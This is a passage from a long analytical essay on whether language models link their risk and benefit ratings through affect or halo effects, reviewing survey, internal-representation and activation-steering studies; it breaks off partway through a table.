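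Those answers are independent random draws, so their expected correlation is zero, however large *λ* and *μ* are. A strongly coupled model might answer 6 or 7 for the risk of nuclear power and 1 or 2 for its benefit, but a 7 would be no more likely than a 6 to accompany a 1. The coupling would appear only in the averages. Asking a thousand times instead of fifty would make those averages more precise but would not add new opinions. If both questions are in one conversation, repeated answers can correlate, because the model reads its randomly drawn first answer before generating the second. That correlation mostly measures how far the model follows its own earlier words.

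Researchers can create more variation by describing a different person in each prompt. Gui and Toubia used 500 such personas for each product in some of their tests. But a correlation across personas measures how the model predicts people's opinions will correlate. A model that accurately predicted biased people's ratings would show a strong inverse correlation even if its own ratings were unbiased. For a single model, the most useful correlation is therefore the one across items, with each rating averaged over many draws. A set of different models would be closer to a population of judges, but it would be small, and the models would probably share much of their training text.

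### When a benefit is evidence of safety

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by changing the information about one technology, as Finucane and colleagues did, so that any constant habit in using the scale cancels out. The main objection is that information about a benefit may be legitimate evidence about risk. Someone who reads that nuclear power supplies much of a country's electricity might infer that regulators have licensed many plants and that the plants have run for years without a disaster. If true risk and benefit correlate at −0.27 across technologies, a statistician who learns that a benefit is one standard deviation higher than expected should lower her estimate of the risk by 0.27 standard deviations. The affect heuristic predicts the same shift, but hers would not depend on any feeling about the technology.

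People make inferences of this kind. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some participants read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. In the basic version of the experiment, this detail changed beliefs about all ten background features they were asked about. For instance, participants who read that the country was a democracy thought it more likely that ten years earlier it had been wealthy, mostly Christian and an American ally. These guesses are reasonable, because real democracies tend to differ from other countries in these ways.

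Language models also fill in details that the prompt leaves out. When Gui and Toubia raised the price of a grocery product in the prompt, GPT-4o mini gave higher estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost. The model's simulated purchases rose and then fell as the price went up, while real shoppers in a survey of about 1,000 Americans became steadily less willing to buy. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) treats this as a problem that experiments on people share, because human participants may also fill in unstated details differently depending on the version they receive.

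Putting the risk data in the prompt answers the objection. Every version would state the same accident record and death rate, and only the description of the benefits would change. In terms of the earlier equations, news about a benefit can change the risk rating in two ways:

change in *R* = change in the estimate of *r* − *λ* × change in *a*

If the prompt already determines the risk *r*, information about the benefit gives the model no reason to revise its estimate of *r*, and the first term on the right is zero. Any change in the average risk rating must then come from something other than inference about the risk. It could come from affect, or from the model interpreting "risk" as risk net of benefit, so the question still has to define the word.

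Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, recommend running the experiment both with and without the fixed information. Suppose praising a technology's benefits lowers a model's risk rating by 0.9 points when the prompt contains no risk data, and by 0.3 points when it does. They call the remaining 0.3 points the controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of the benefit news while the risk information stays fixed. The 0.6-point difference suggests that inferences about risk explain part of the original change, but they may not account for all 0.6 points, because stating the risk may also make the model respond less to praise. In one of their examples, on nominees to the US Supreme Court, most of the effect of a nominee's race on public support disappeared when respondents also learned the nominee's party, apparently because they had been using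 race to guess the party.

Fixing the data controls only for the facts that the prompt includes. In another version of the democracy experiment, Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's alliances, trade and military strength. This reduced differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but participants still drew different conclusions about the country's wealth and religion. If a prompt gives only nuclear power's death rate, a model can still make inferences about radioactive waste or weapons. The analyst should therefore ask about the same kind of risk that the data describe.

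A model can also give stated facts too much weight. When Gui and Toubia added a competing product's price to a prompt about Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more. A death rate in the prompt might similarly dominate a model's risk rating. If the rating still falls after the praise, that is good evidence of coupling, but if it doesn't, the model may still couple risk and benefit in ordinary use, when nobody supplies the figures.

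Dafoe and colleagues had more success with a version in which chance decided whether the country stayed democratic. A gunman shot the president, who either survived or died, and the death led to a military coup. Most of the differences in background beliefs became much smaller. An equivalent for nuclear power could describe a single reactor before and after a rise in the price of natural gas, which makes the reactor's electricity more valuable without making the reactor safer. Such stories still need care. A similar experiment with a lottery for subsidised childcare reduced the unwanted inferences but didn't eliminate them. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people who read that they had won may have assumed that the company offered more places.

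## What liking and disliking can mean in a language model

Testing whether affect distorts a model's risk ratings requires measuring the affect separately. Researchers can ask people how much they like each technology. With a language model, they can use three stand-ins for liking: the feeling the model reports, the attitude it states, and the topic's position on an internal valence direction.

Take pesticides. For a reported feeling, she could ask the model how pesticides make it feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). For a stated attitude, she could ask whether it agrees that farmers should use fewer of them. If she can run the model on her own machine, she could also give it a plain sentence such as "The farmer bought pesticides", record the activation *h* at one layer and work out how far it lies along the valence direction *v*:

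position = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |*v*| is the length of *v*. The position means little by itself, so she would compare it with the position for "The farmer bought seeds".

These measures could easily disagree. The model might report a feeling of 0 because its developers trained it not to claim feelings, agree that farmers should use fewer pesticides because many articles recommend it, and have a strongly negative internal position because "pesticides" often appears near "poison". This example is hypothetical, since researchers have tried these measures on money, environmental policy and emotional stories, but not on pesticides.

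### Reported feelings

Marks and Vollberg ran the most detailed study of reported feelings, testing nine post-trained models and one base model. The models used the scale from −50 to +50 to rate how it would feel to win or lose between 20p and £12 on a fifty-fifty bet. Only GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 were tested in all three conditions: "single evaluation", with one amount per prompt; "memory", in which each prompt also listed the model's earlier trials and answers; and "joint evaluation", with all the amounts in one prompt.

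Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with curves of the form *βx^ρ*, where *x* is the sum in pounds. The scale *β* is the strength of the feeling about £1, and the exponent *ρ* measures how fast the feeling grows with the sum. If *ρ* is 1, doubling the sum doubles the rating. If *ρ* is close to 0, every sum gets nearly the same rating.

| Condition | Exponent *ρ* in the two models | Effect of doubling the sum |
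|---|---|---|
| Single evaluation | about 0.16 to 0.20 | 12 to 15% stronger |
| Memory | about 0.34 to 0.56 | 27 to 47% stronger |
| Joint evaluation | about 0.87 to 0.98 | 83 to 97% stronger |

When each sum had its own prompt, all nine post-trained models gave strongly curved ratings. GPT-4o mini was the most extreme, with an exponent of at most 0.03, so its fitted rating for £12 was at most 13 per cent stronger than its rating for 20p. If models report feelings about technologies in the same way, asking about each technology separately would show whether a model is for or against pesticides, for example, but very little about how strongly. Asking about all sixty technologies in one prompt would spread the ratings out, but each rating would depend on what else was on the list.

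Eight of the nine post-trained models also rated gains more intensely than equal losses in single evaluation. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 about +50 on average, and losses of the same size about −26. For sums up to £2, the averages were about +38 and −10. People who did the same task in an earlier experiment felt roughly as strongly about losses as about gains. The imbalance also depended on context. It vanished in GPT-5 nano and reversed in Kimi K2.5 when all the sums were in one prompt.

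The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same imbalance, with fitted ratings of +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, so the imbalance may not come from post-training, which rewards agreeable language. Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary because it comes from an earlier experiment with slightly different prompts. They suggest that models may inherit the imbalance from human language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. If so, reported feelings could understate a model's dislike of pesticides.

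The models also chose between gambles and guaranteed sums. Most of them largely chose the option with the higher average payoff. They would be expected to gamble more if their choices had followed the feelings they reported, which were much stronger for wins than for losses. Their choices gave losses 0.88 to 1.59 times the weight of gains, compared with a standard human estimate of 2.25.

As a more direct test, Marks and Vollberg tried to predict each simulated participant's choices from its own ratings. The ratings beat the best prediction based on money in only one case, Kimi K2.5 with its earlier answers in view. Even then, they did no better than a money-based prediction fitted to each participant separately. The models may still have the same values for feelings and choices, because every choice involves a comparison, and in most cases the imbalance in the ratings also weakened or disappeared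 once the models could compare sums.

Another problem is that a model's report of its current state may have little to do with its activations before it was asked. In *Don't Ask* (2026), Martorell and Bianchi generated 100 conversations with each of eight models, which had between 1 and 27 billion parameters. At every turn they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9, and compared each rating with the position of the model's activations along a matching internal direction. Even where the two were reliably and positively related, the position before the question explained only 2 per cent of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 13.6 per cent for the position after it.

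The question had typically moved the activations about three standard deviations along the direction, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far. Larger models' ratings were no closer to the earlier state than smaller models' ratings, and no more specific to the state in question. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their directions may capture the emotional tone of a conversation rather than a separate internal state. Still, a model's report about pesticides could reflect a state that the question created rather than one present when the model rated their risk.

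Models' reports of their feelings do carry some information, however. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models rated how happy a conversation had made them and also picked the happier of two conversations. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47, and they agreed better in more capable models. Reported feelings can therefore serve as one measure among several, but they are too weak to use alone.

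### Stated attitudes

Attitude surveys are easier to compare with human data. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models 17 statements from a survey of 2,552 German adults. Seven statements make up an "affect" score and ten a "cognition" score, each from 0 to 10. Nineteen models scored above the average German on both, and four scored below on both. The differences were mostly modest, with 22 models within one standard deviation of the human average. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin made a clear difference.

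The affect score doesn't measure only affect. Some of its statements are about emotions, such as being outraged by deforestation, but one is that climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany and another is that people greatly exaggerate its consequences. The equivalent statement about pesticides, that people exaggerate their dangers, is a judgement of risk. An analyst who used such a score to predict a model's risk ratings would find a correlation even without any affect heuristic, because both would measure perceived risk. She should use only statements that express approval or disapproval without claiming anything about harm or usefulness.

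Stated attitudes also depend on who seems to be asking. Kunkel and colleagues tested three models with prompts that either gave the model a role ("You are a CFO") or described the user ("I am a CFO"). They plotted each model's affect and cognition scores as a point and measured how far the point moved from its usual position, averaging over six professional roles.

| Model | Average shift when the model has the role | Average shift when the user has the role |
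|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

These distances don't show the direction of the shifts, but Kunkel and colleagues describe the shifts as mirroring the user's stated ideology. For example, playing an economic liberal tended to lower both scores, and playing an employee of an environmental organisation raised both in all three models. The models did not imitate real groups very accurately. When the prompt described one of five types of German, from committed environmentalists to populist opponents of environmental policy, the models' scores differed from that group's real scores by about two points on average.

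The attitude a model states depends partly on the conversation. A model might disapprove of pesticides when a stranger asks but not when the user says she works for a pesticide company, and its risk and benefit ratings might change too. Researchers therefore need to measure the attitude with the same instructions and user description as the ratings, but in a separate conversation.

### Valence inside the network

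An internal position doesn't depend on how the model answers questions about liking. Much recent work on internal positions follows a study in which Anthropic researchers looked for "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026) repeated the core of that study on Gemma 2 27B, a Google base model, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. He used 205,200 short stories, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, he averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. He then found the direction along which the 171 vectors differed most.

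The procedure wasn't set up to look for valence, but the direction it found ran roughly from terrified to cheerful. Across 45 emotions, the vectors' positions along it had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Claude. With so few emotions, the difference could be due to chance. Since a base model has had no post-training, pre-training on text must be enough to produce a direction like this.

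van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, applied the method to two smaller models with far fewer stories. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), by Radwan, Liu and colleagues, uses a shorter recipe, with paraphrases of just nine emotional stories, on 14 models. The correlations below come from different sets of human ratings and test materials, so small differences between rows mean little.

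| Model | Correlation with human valence ratings |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 at the best layer |
| Apertus 8B | 0.76 at the best layer |
| Six Qwen3 models and Mistral 7B | above 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout and two Gemma models | intermediate |
| Pythia, TinyLlama and BLOOM | too weak to detect |

The correlation varied a good deal between layers, so the "best layer" figures do not describe the whole network. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the network. In Gemma 4 E4B, it was strong early on but, with one of the two sets of stories, had fallen almost to zero by layer 18 of 42. The direction also changed from layer to layer, and van der Ben and colleagues say that some of the directions they found in Apertus may be noise. An analyst who measured the position of "pesticides" at the wrong layer could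 conclude that a model had no opinion of them. The direction can also differ between models. Radwan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.995 between the directions in different sizes of Qwen3, but only 0.585 between different families of models.

Even a good direction captures only part of what a model represents about good and bad. The one in Qwen3-4B ranked a random positive film review above a random negative one 83 per cent of the time. Radwan and colleagues removed this direction from the activations and trained a new classifier on what was left. The classifier scored 90.7 per cent on the same measure, compared with 90.9 per cent before the removal. A model could therefore be neutral about pesticides along the chosen direction and still represent them as bad somewhere else.

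The opposite error is to mistake a word's associations for an evaluation of the thing it names. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's static embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent word fragments before the network has processed any context. Data of this kind can also partly predict how risky people consider something. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Researchers usually predict perceived risk from people's ratings of a source's characteristics, such as how much they dread it. A combination of text embeddings and embeddings built from free associations, the words that a topic brings to people's minds, predicted perceived risk about as well and captured aspects related to affect that the usual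 method missed.

Free associations come from asking people, so the result doesn't show that text alone is enough. But it makes it plausible that a language model could learn to associate the word "pesticides" with both negative valence and high risk, without inferring one from the other.

It is also unclear whose valence a direction measures. Williams argues that current experiments don't adequately separate a model's own valence from preferences, value judgements, role-play and the feelings it attributes to others. The Anthropic researchers, for example, found no significant difference between how Claude represents the emotions of its own assistant character and those of people in a story. A passage about a farm worker who is afraid of pesticides might therefore score as negative because of the worker's fear. Confusing valence with a value judgement is less of a problem here, because a judgement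 that pesticides are bad could serve as the shortcut just as well.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offer a way to tell an evaluation from a description. They had two open models choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in the activations that predicted the choices. In Gemma 3 27B, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones along this direction, but 1.15 points higher when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. A similar measure, built from a separate program that encodes the content of text, still scored harmful tasks lower, so the content of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal. Prompts such as "you adore cheese" also raised the scores of tasks about cheese.

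The analyst could do the same with pesticides by telling the model that it adores them. If their position doesn't change, she is probably measuring the word's associations. The preference direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it isn't a pure measure of liking either.

### Whether affective biases are beyond a model's reach

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, argue that language models cannot reproduce biases that depend critically on emotion, such as panic selling, because they feel no fear or regret. They gave investment problems to four models, all now old, with prompts describing different kinds of investor. When the prompt described a loss-averse investor, the weight the models put on losses relative to gains rose from 1.12 to 3.00, above the human figure of 2.25. But the models hardly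 showed the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell winning investments too soon and keep losing ones too long. They scored at most 0.21 on Yee and Koh's measure of this effect, compared with 1.60 for people. Yee and Koh favour the explanation that models have no emotional attachment to what they own.

Marks and Vollberg's findings partly support this view, since newer models showed little loss aversion in their choices and the feelings they reported about money did not follow the human pattern. But cognitive and emotional biases are hard to separate. The prompt that produced such strong loss aversion described an investor who finds losses particularly painful, so describing a feeling was enough to produce the bias. The weak disposition effect may have a simpler cause. Yee and Koh themselves suggest that models generally show less bias than people because their training text presents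 biases as mistakes to avoid.

The affect heuristic needs only an evaluation that stays attached to the thing judged, although panic selling may need fear. The hidden traces that Berg and Kaiser created come close to such an evaluation. They affected a model's choice between two places about as much when the passages described another person's visit as when they described the model's own, and they also affected its predictions of what a third person would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model represents the valence as a property of the place, not as a record of its own state during the visit. This weakens the case that the model has feelings, but a valence attached to a place closely resembles the positive and negative tags that Slovic and colleagues think people consult.

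Two of their seven models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, showed no robust effect of this kind, though Gilg and colleagues could control most of Gemma's choices by changing its activations along their preference direction. Both experiments concern what a model chooses. A model could prefer one place to another because of such a tag and still estimate the dangers of both accurately.

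## Does one evaluation spill over into separate judgements?

A model links its ratings of risk and benefit only if its overall evaluation of a technology affects its answers to narrower questions about that technology. Psychologists call this a halo effect. A teacher who likes a pupil, for example, may give the pupil's essays better marks than they deserve. For the affect heuristic, the overall evaluation must shift both the risk rating and the benefit rating, in opposite directions.

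Researchers have looked for spillover in models between other attributes, though apparently not yet between risk and benefit. An advantage of this indirect evidence is that the researchers could choose unrelated attributes. A power source's accident record may be related to its usefulness, but the number of grammatical errors in a sentence has no bearing on the morality of the act it describes. The covariance of the true values in the earlier equations is then roughly zero, so a large correlation between a model's ratings must come from the model.

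### Morality, grammar and price

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value. They took 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, and wrote four versions of each, ranging from no grammatical errors to at least four, for a total of 68. A second set of 68 described the same acts but added an object at one of four price levels. In one version, the kidney donor notices a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist, and in another, a far more expensive Patek Philippe.

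People kept morality and grammar separate. One group rated the morality of the acts and another rated the grammar, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.05. For the objects, Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the standard and did not ask people to estimate them, so we don't know whether people would have kept price and morality as separate.

The models rated ten randomly chosen sentences per prompt, on one quality at a time, from −10 to +10. Many of them gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about wrongdoing. One grammatically perfect sentence is about a parent who abandons their children at a rest stop. People rated its grammar 8.22 on average, while Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, rated it −3.77. Across the 68 sentences, that model's morality and grammar ratings correlated at 0.46. The correlation was significant in 11 of the 31 models in the main comparison.

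Spillover into price was more common, with significant correlations in 19 of the 31 models. The table shows a selection, and its last column uses the logarithm of the retail price.

| Model | Price rating with morality rating | Price rating with actual price |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.28 | 0.78 |
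| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.01 | 0.96 |

Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings followed the morality of the scene much more closely than the price of the object in it. The models at the bottom of the table, which had the best knowledge of prices, showed no spillover. A lack of knowledge may make spillover possible, since models might then fall back on a general impression, much as Slovic and colleagues think people do. But it isn't enough to cause spillover, because two older models with poor knowledge of prices, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0, showed none (correlations with morality of 0.00 and −0.04). The number of parameters had almost no relationship with the strength of the effect.

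The spillover also went in only one direction, as the models' morality ratings hardly depended on grammar or price. Those ratings closely matched people's, with correlations of at least 0.91.

This asymmetry matters for the affect heuristic because a one-sided text about a technology's benefits is supposed to change the risk rating by first changing how much people like the technology. If specific facts never changed a model's overall evaluation, that first step would fail. The model's risk and benefit ratings could still have a strong inverse correlation across technologies, because its existing evaluation of each technology would distort both, but a one-sided text might hardly change them. However, the asymmetry may not extend to technologies, because a technology's usefulness is much more relevant to whether it is good than the price of a nurse's watch is to whether a donor is good.

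### Testing the cause inside the network

To find out whether moral information was interfering with the other ratings, Cho and colleagues altered the activations of three open models. They found a moral direction *d*, with a length of 1, by the same kind of subtraction that Berg and Kaiser used for valence, this time with 48 descriptions of good acts and 48 of bad ones. While the model was rating grammar or price, they replaced each activation *h* with

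*h* − 2(*h* · *d*)*d*

Subtracting (*h* · *d*)*d* once would remove the part of the activation that lies along the moral direction. Subtracting it twice reverses that part.

The reversal made the price ratings more accurate. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the ratings and actual prices was 0.20 in tests on random subsets of the sentences, and the reversal raised it to 0.55 at the most effective layer. Grammar ratings also improved, and the other two models showed similar gains. Ratings of animal sizes did not change, so the intervention was not altering every answer.

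This is better evidence of a cause than the correlations are. Removing the moral part once, however, had no reliable effect, even on ratings of morality, so the researchers reversed it. The reversal improved accuracy, although one would expect a full reversal to make the spillover run backwards, with kind acts lowering the price ratings. The improvement suggests that the network also represents morality along other directions, and that the reversed part cancelled some of their influence.

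In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between sentences' positions along the moral and economic directions was 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17. An analyst who looked for coupling between risk and benefit at a single layer could therefore find a positive or a negative correlation, depending on the layer. To test for coupling, she would need to change the activations and see how the ratings changed.

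Post-training is unlikely to be the only source of the overlap. The base versions of the three models rate things too poorly for the ordinary test, but their positions along the moral direction also correlated with their positions along each of the other two directions.

### Moral disapproval or unpleasantness

Immoral acts are usually unpleasant to read about, so a general sense of good and bad might explain these results. Cho and colleagues tested this with 17 morally neutral scenes, ranging from stepping out into the first warm day after a long winter to finding a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. They added the same kinds of grammatical errors and the same objects as before. If a general sense of good and bad is responsible, the rat scene should lower ratings of grammar and price as theft does.

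In most models, pleasantness did not spill over into the other ratings. Among the 11 models whose grammar ratings had followed morality, only Gemma 3 4B showed a significant correlation between pleasantness and grammar (0.29), and it was weaker than the correlation between morality and grammar. Pleasantness correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of the 19 models. In 16 of the 19, it correlated with price more weakly than morality did.

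The three exceptions were Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.4 nano, where pleasantness predicted price ratings at least as well as morality did. The correlation with price was 0.85 for pleasantness and 0.73 for morality in Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.49 and 0.46 in GPT-5.4 nano.

Cho and colleagues then wrote scenes in which good people had bad luck and bad people had good luck. In one, a market trader who has sold almost nothing all morning runs after a customer to return an overpayment, and in its counterpart a trader who has sold out keeps the money. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated how moral and how pleasant each scene was. The two qualities were still related, but their correlation in the price set fell from 1.00 to 0.67. Qwen2.5 7B's morality and price ratings correlated at 0.45 on these scenes, and at 0.46 after adjusting for pleasantness.

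Cho and colleagues conclude that the spillover comes from moral value specifically rather than from valence. This is persuasive for most of their models, and it counts against affect as an explanation for the results. Qwen2.5 7B is harder to classify because pleasantness alone moved its price ratings, but morality also had an effect that pleasantness could not explain.

The affect heuristic relies on a single overall evaluation, which ought to respond to a rotting animal as well as to a thief. Spillover that is mainly moral would therefore fit the heuristic poorly, even if moral disapproval is a quick sense that something is bad, and so a kind of affect. If spillover in most models is mainly moral, their risk ratings would be least trustworthy for technologies that many people condemn, such as autonomous weapons, and more trustworthy for ones that are only unpleasant to think about, such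 as sewage treatment. Nuclear power could fall into either group, depending on whether the model's training text describes it as immoral or as hazardous.

### A shared axis for "good" and "true"

Other research suggests that models use much the same internal direction to represent whether something is good and whether to agree with a claim. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and recorded its activations at the last position before the answer. They then calculated the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they varied most, for 134 statements chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed.

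At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer. The researchers then found the main direction for two other tasks. In one, the model judged whether single words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative. In the other, it judged claims about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b".

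The words' positions along the original direction correlated at 0.964 with their positions along the word-valence direction. The equivalent correlation for the alphabet claims was 0.995. The original direction therefore seemed to represent both how good something is and whether the model agrees with a claim, so Lu and colleagues named it the Valence-Assent Axis.

These correlations make the directions look more alike than they are. They measure whether two directions put the same items in similar positions, and the alphabet claims fall into just two groups, those the model accepts and those it rejects. Any two directions that clearly separate these groups will produce a correlation close to 1. Lu and colleagues also compared the directions themselves, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and found a similarity of 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth. That is a large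 overlap for lists of thousands of numbers, but much of each direction is still specific to its task.

"True" here means what the model accepts as true. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, accepted claims ranked above rejected ones along the truth direction 99.9 per cent of the time, but true claims ranked above false ones only 72 per cent of the time.

Adding the axis to the activations in the positive direction made the model more supportive of the original statements and made it rate news headlines as more positive. When the model had to choose between two words without being asked a question, adding the axis shifted its choice for pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect for pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The effects on statements and headlines appeared in all eight models tested, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

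The push also distorted the model's reasoning, even when the model had to write its reasoning before its answer. When it was pushed towards agreeing that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, the model explained how they differ when pushed towards "no" and how they are related when pushed towards "yes".

In another task, the model had to evaluate 30 debatable statements. When it was pushed hardest towards opposition, 66.7 per cent of its arguments were still factually correct and consistent with its conclusion, compared with only 36.7 per cent when it was pushed hardest towards support. The difference may come from the choice of statements, which included conspiracy theories and pseudoscience that are easier to oppose with good arguments than to defend. A sensible explanation of a risk rating therefore does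 not prove that the rating came from that explanation.

### What the axis predicts for risk and benefit

The two halves of the axis should have different effects, so it doesn't follow from this that models must couple risk and benefit. A push towards "good" should lower a model's risk rating for nuclear power and raise its benefit rating. A push towards "yes" should make the model agree more with both "nuclear power is risky" and "nuclear power is beneficial".

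Let *s* be the size of the push, and let *κ* measure how much it increases agreement with any statement. As before, *λ* and *μ* measure how much a favourable evaluation lowers the risk rating and raises the benefit rating. Then

*R* = *r* − *λs* + *κs*

*B* = *b* + *μs* + *κs*

If *s* varies between technologies and is unrelated to the facts about them, it adds −(*λ* − *κ*)(*μ* + *κ*) var(*s*) to the covariance of the ratings. With *λ* and *μ* both at 0.8, as in the earlier example, and a variance of 1, the result depends heavily on *κ*:

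| Tendency to agree, *κ* | Contribution to the covariance |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.4 | −0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.2 | +0.80 |

The axis therefore produces an inverse correlation only if its effect on agreement is smaller than its effect on perceived risk through valence. If the two effects are equal, even a strongly biased model will show no extra correlation. If the effect on agreement is larger, technologies will tend to get high ratings for both risk and benefit, or low ratings for both.

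The calculation also assumes that a technology has the same position on the axis whichever question the model is answering, which Lu and colleagues did not show. They measured the position after the model had read the whole question, just before it answered. A model that considers nuclear power both risky and beneficial could be at the "yes" end of the axis for each question. Using one scale for two judgements doesn't force them to agree or disagree. The two judgements would be coupled only if something about nuclear power itself shifted the position for both questions.

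The analyst could separate agreement from valence by reversing the wording. Suppose she steers the model and measures its agreement with "nuclear power is risky" and "nuclear power is safe", treating safety as the exact opposite of risk:

agreement with "risky" = *r* − *λs* + *κs*

agreement with "safe" = −*r* + *λs* + *κs*

Half the difference between the two is *r* − *λs*, which excludes the tendency to agree, and half their sum is *κs*, which measures only that tendency. She could do the same for benefit with "useful" and "useless".

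Asking for numbers instead of agreement would not avoid the problem. Lu and colleagues used two rating scales, both with 9 as the favourable end, so their steering may have worked partly by making high numbers more likely. A scale on which 7 means "extremely risky" would help to separate this effect from a change in evaluation, because a more favourable evaluation should lower the number.

### Names, labels and sympathy

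Halo studies change an irrelevant detail and test whether a model's ratings move. Of these, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the mechanism behind the affect heuristic. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, dimensionality, coherence and tellability. The researchers supplied every ingredient as a sentence, so a model could not recognise its own writing style.

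Chae and colleagues found that the judges did not favour their own selections when these were unlabelled. This result controls for the quality of the selections and excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored similarly and labelled them as the judge's own or another language model's. Half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on all four qualities, and their actual source had no significant effect.

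One irrelevant fact therefore moved four separate ratings in the same direction. Either a favourable impression or a tendency to give higher numbers could explain this, because all four qualities are desirable. The study would have been more informative about risk and benefit if the judges had also rated an undesirable quality, such as how predictable the story would be. A favourable impression should lower that score, while a tendency to give higher numbers should raise it. The judges also gave all four scores in a single response, so some of the agreement may arise because the first score influenced the later ones.

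Famous names can affect a model's choices too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) had a model act as an investor and choose which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer of one, rather than an unknown person, shifted the result by about 13 percentage points. The paper calls this a halo effect, but a famous backer brings money and publicity, so the endorsement may be real evidence that a business will succeed. A clearer test would be whether the endorsement also led the model to rate the description as better written.

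In another experiment with the same pair of descriptions, asking which business was "a better idea" instead of which was more likely to succeed changed the result by only 0.3 points. Asking which was better written changed it by 12 to 13 points. The model thus judged writing quality separately from commercial promise, but made little distinction between a better idea and a business more likely to succeed. Both experiments used only 20 runs per condition and one pair of businesses, so they are weak evidence of how large such effects usually are.

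Legal scenarios give less consistent results. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models short cases, changed one detail at a time, and got about ten usable answers per condition.

- When the defendant in a discrimination case was a prestigious company, the models awarded employees between 1.6 and about 3 times as much compensation. The human benchmark was 3 times.
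- When an embezzler was a doctor rather than a receptionist, DeepSeek V3.1 added about a year to the sentence. Three other models changed it by about three months or less, in either direction, and the fifth gave no usable answers.
- When an expert witness came from Yale rather than Ohio State, ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in people.

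The compensation result is the largest, but it is doubtful evidence of a halo. Prestige counted against the company, and a model could reasonably infer that a famous firm is richer and pays its staff more.

Another of Liu's scenarios is harder to explain by inference. A student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. All five models rated Lucia's character more highly when the classmate broke the iPad, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, although she had acted the same way in both versions. The human benchmark was a difference of 0.5 points. The pattern is consistent with sympathy for Lucia raising the ratings of her character, which is the kind of spillover the affect heuristic requires, but ten answers per version are too few to measure it precisely.

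### When spillover is general, partial or absent

Changing the instructions can remove much of the spillover. Cho and colleagues repeated their tests on the affected models with three additions to the prompt and counted how many still had a significant correlation with morality.

| Prompt | Models with spillover into grammar | Models with spillover into price |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 19 |
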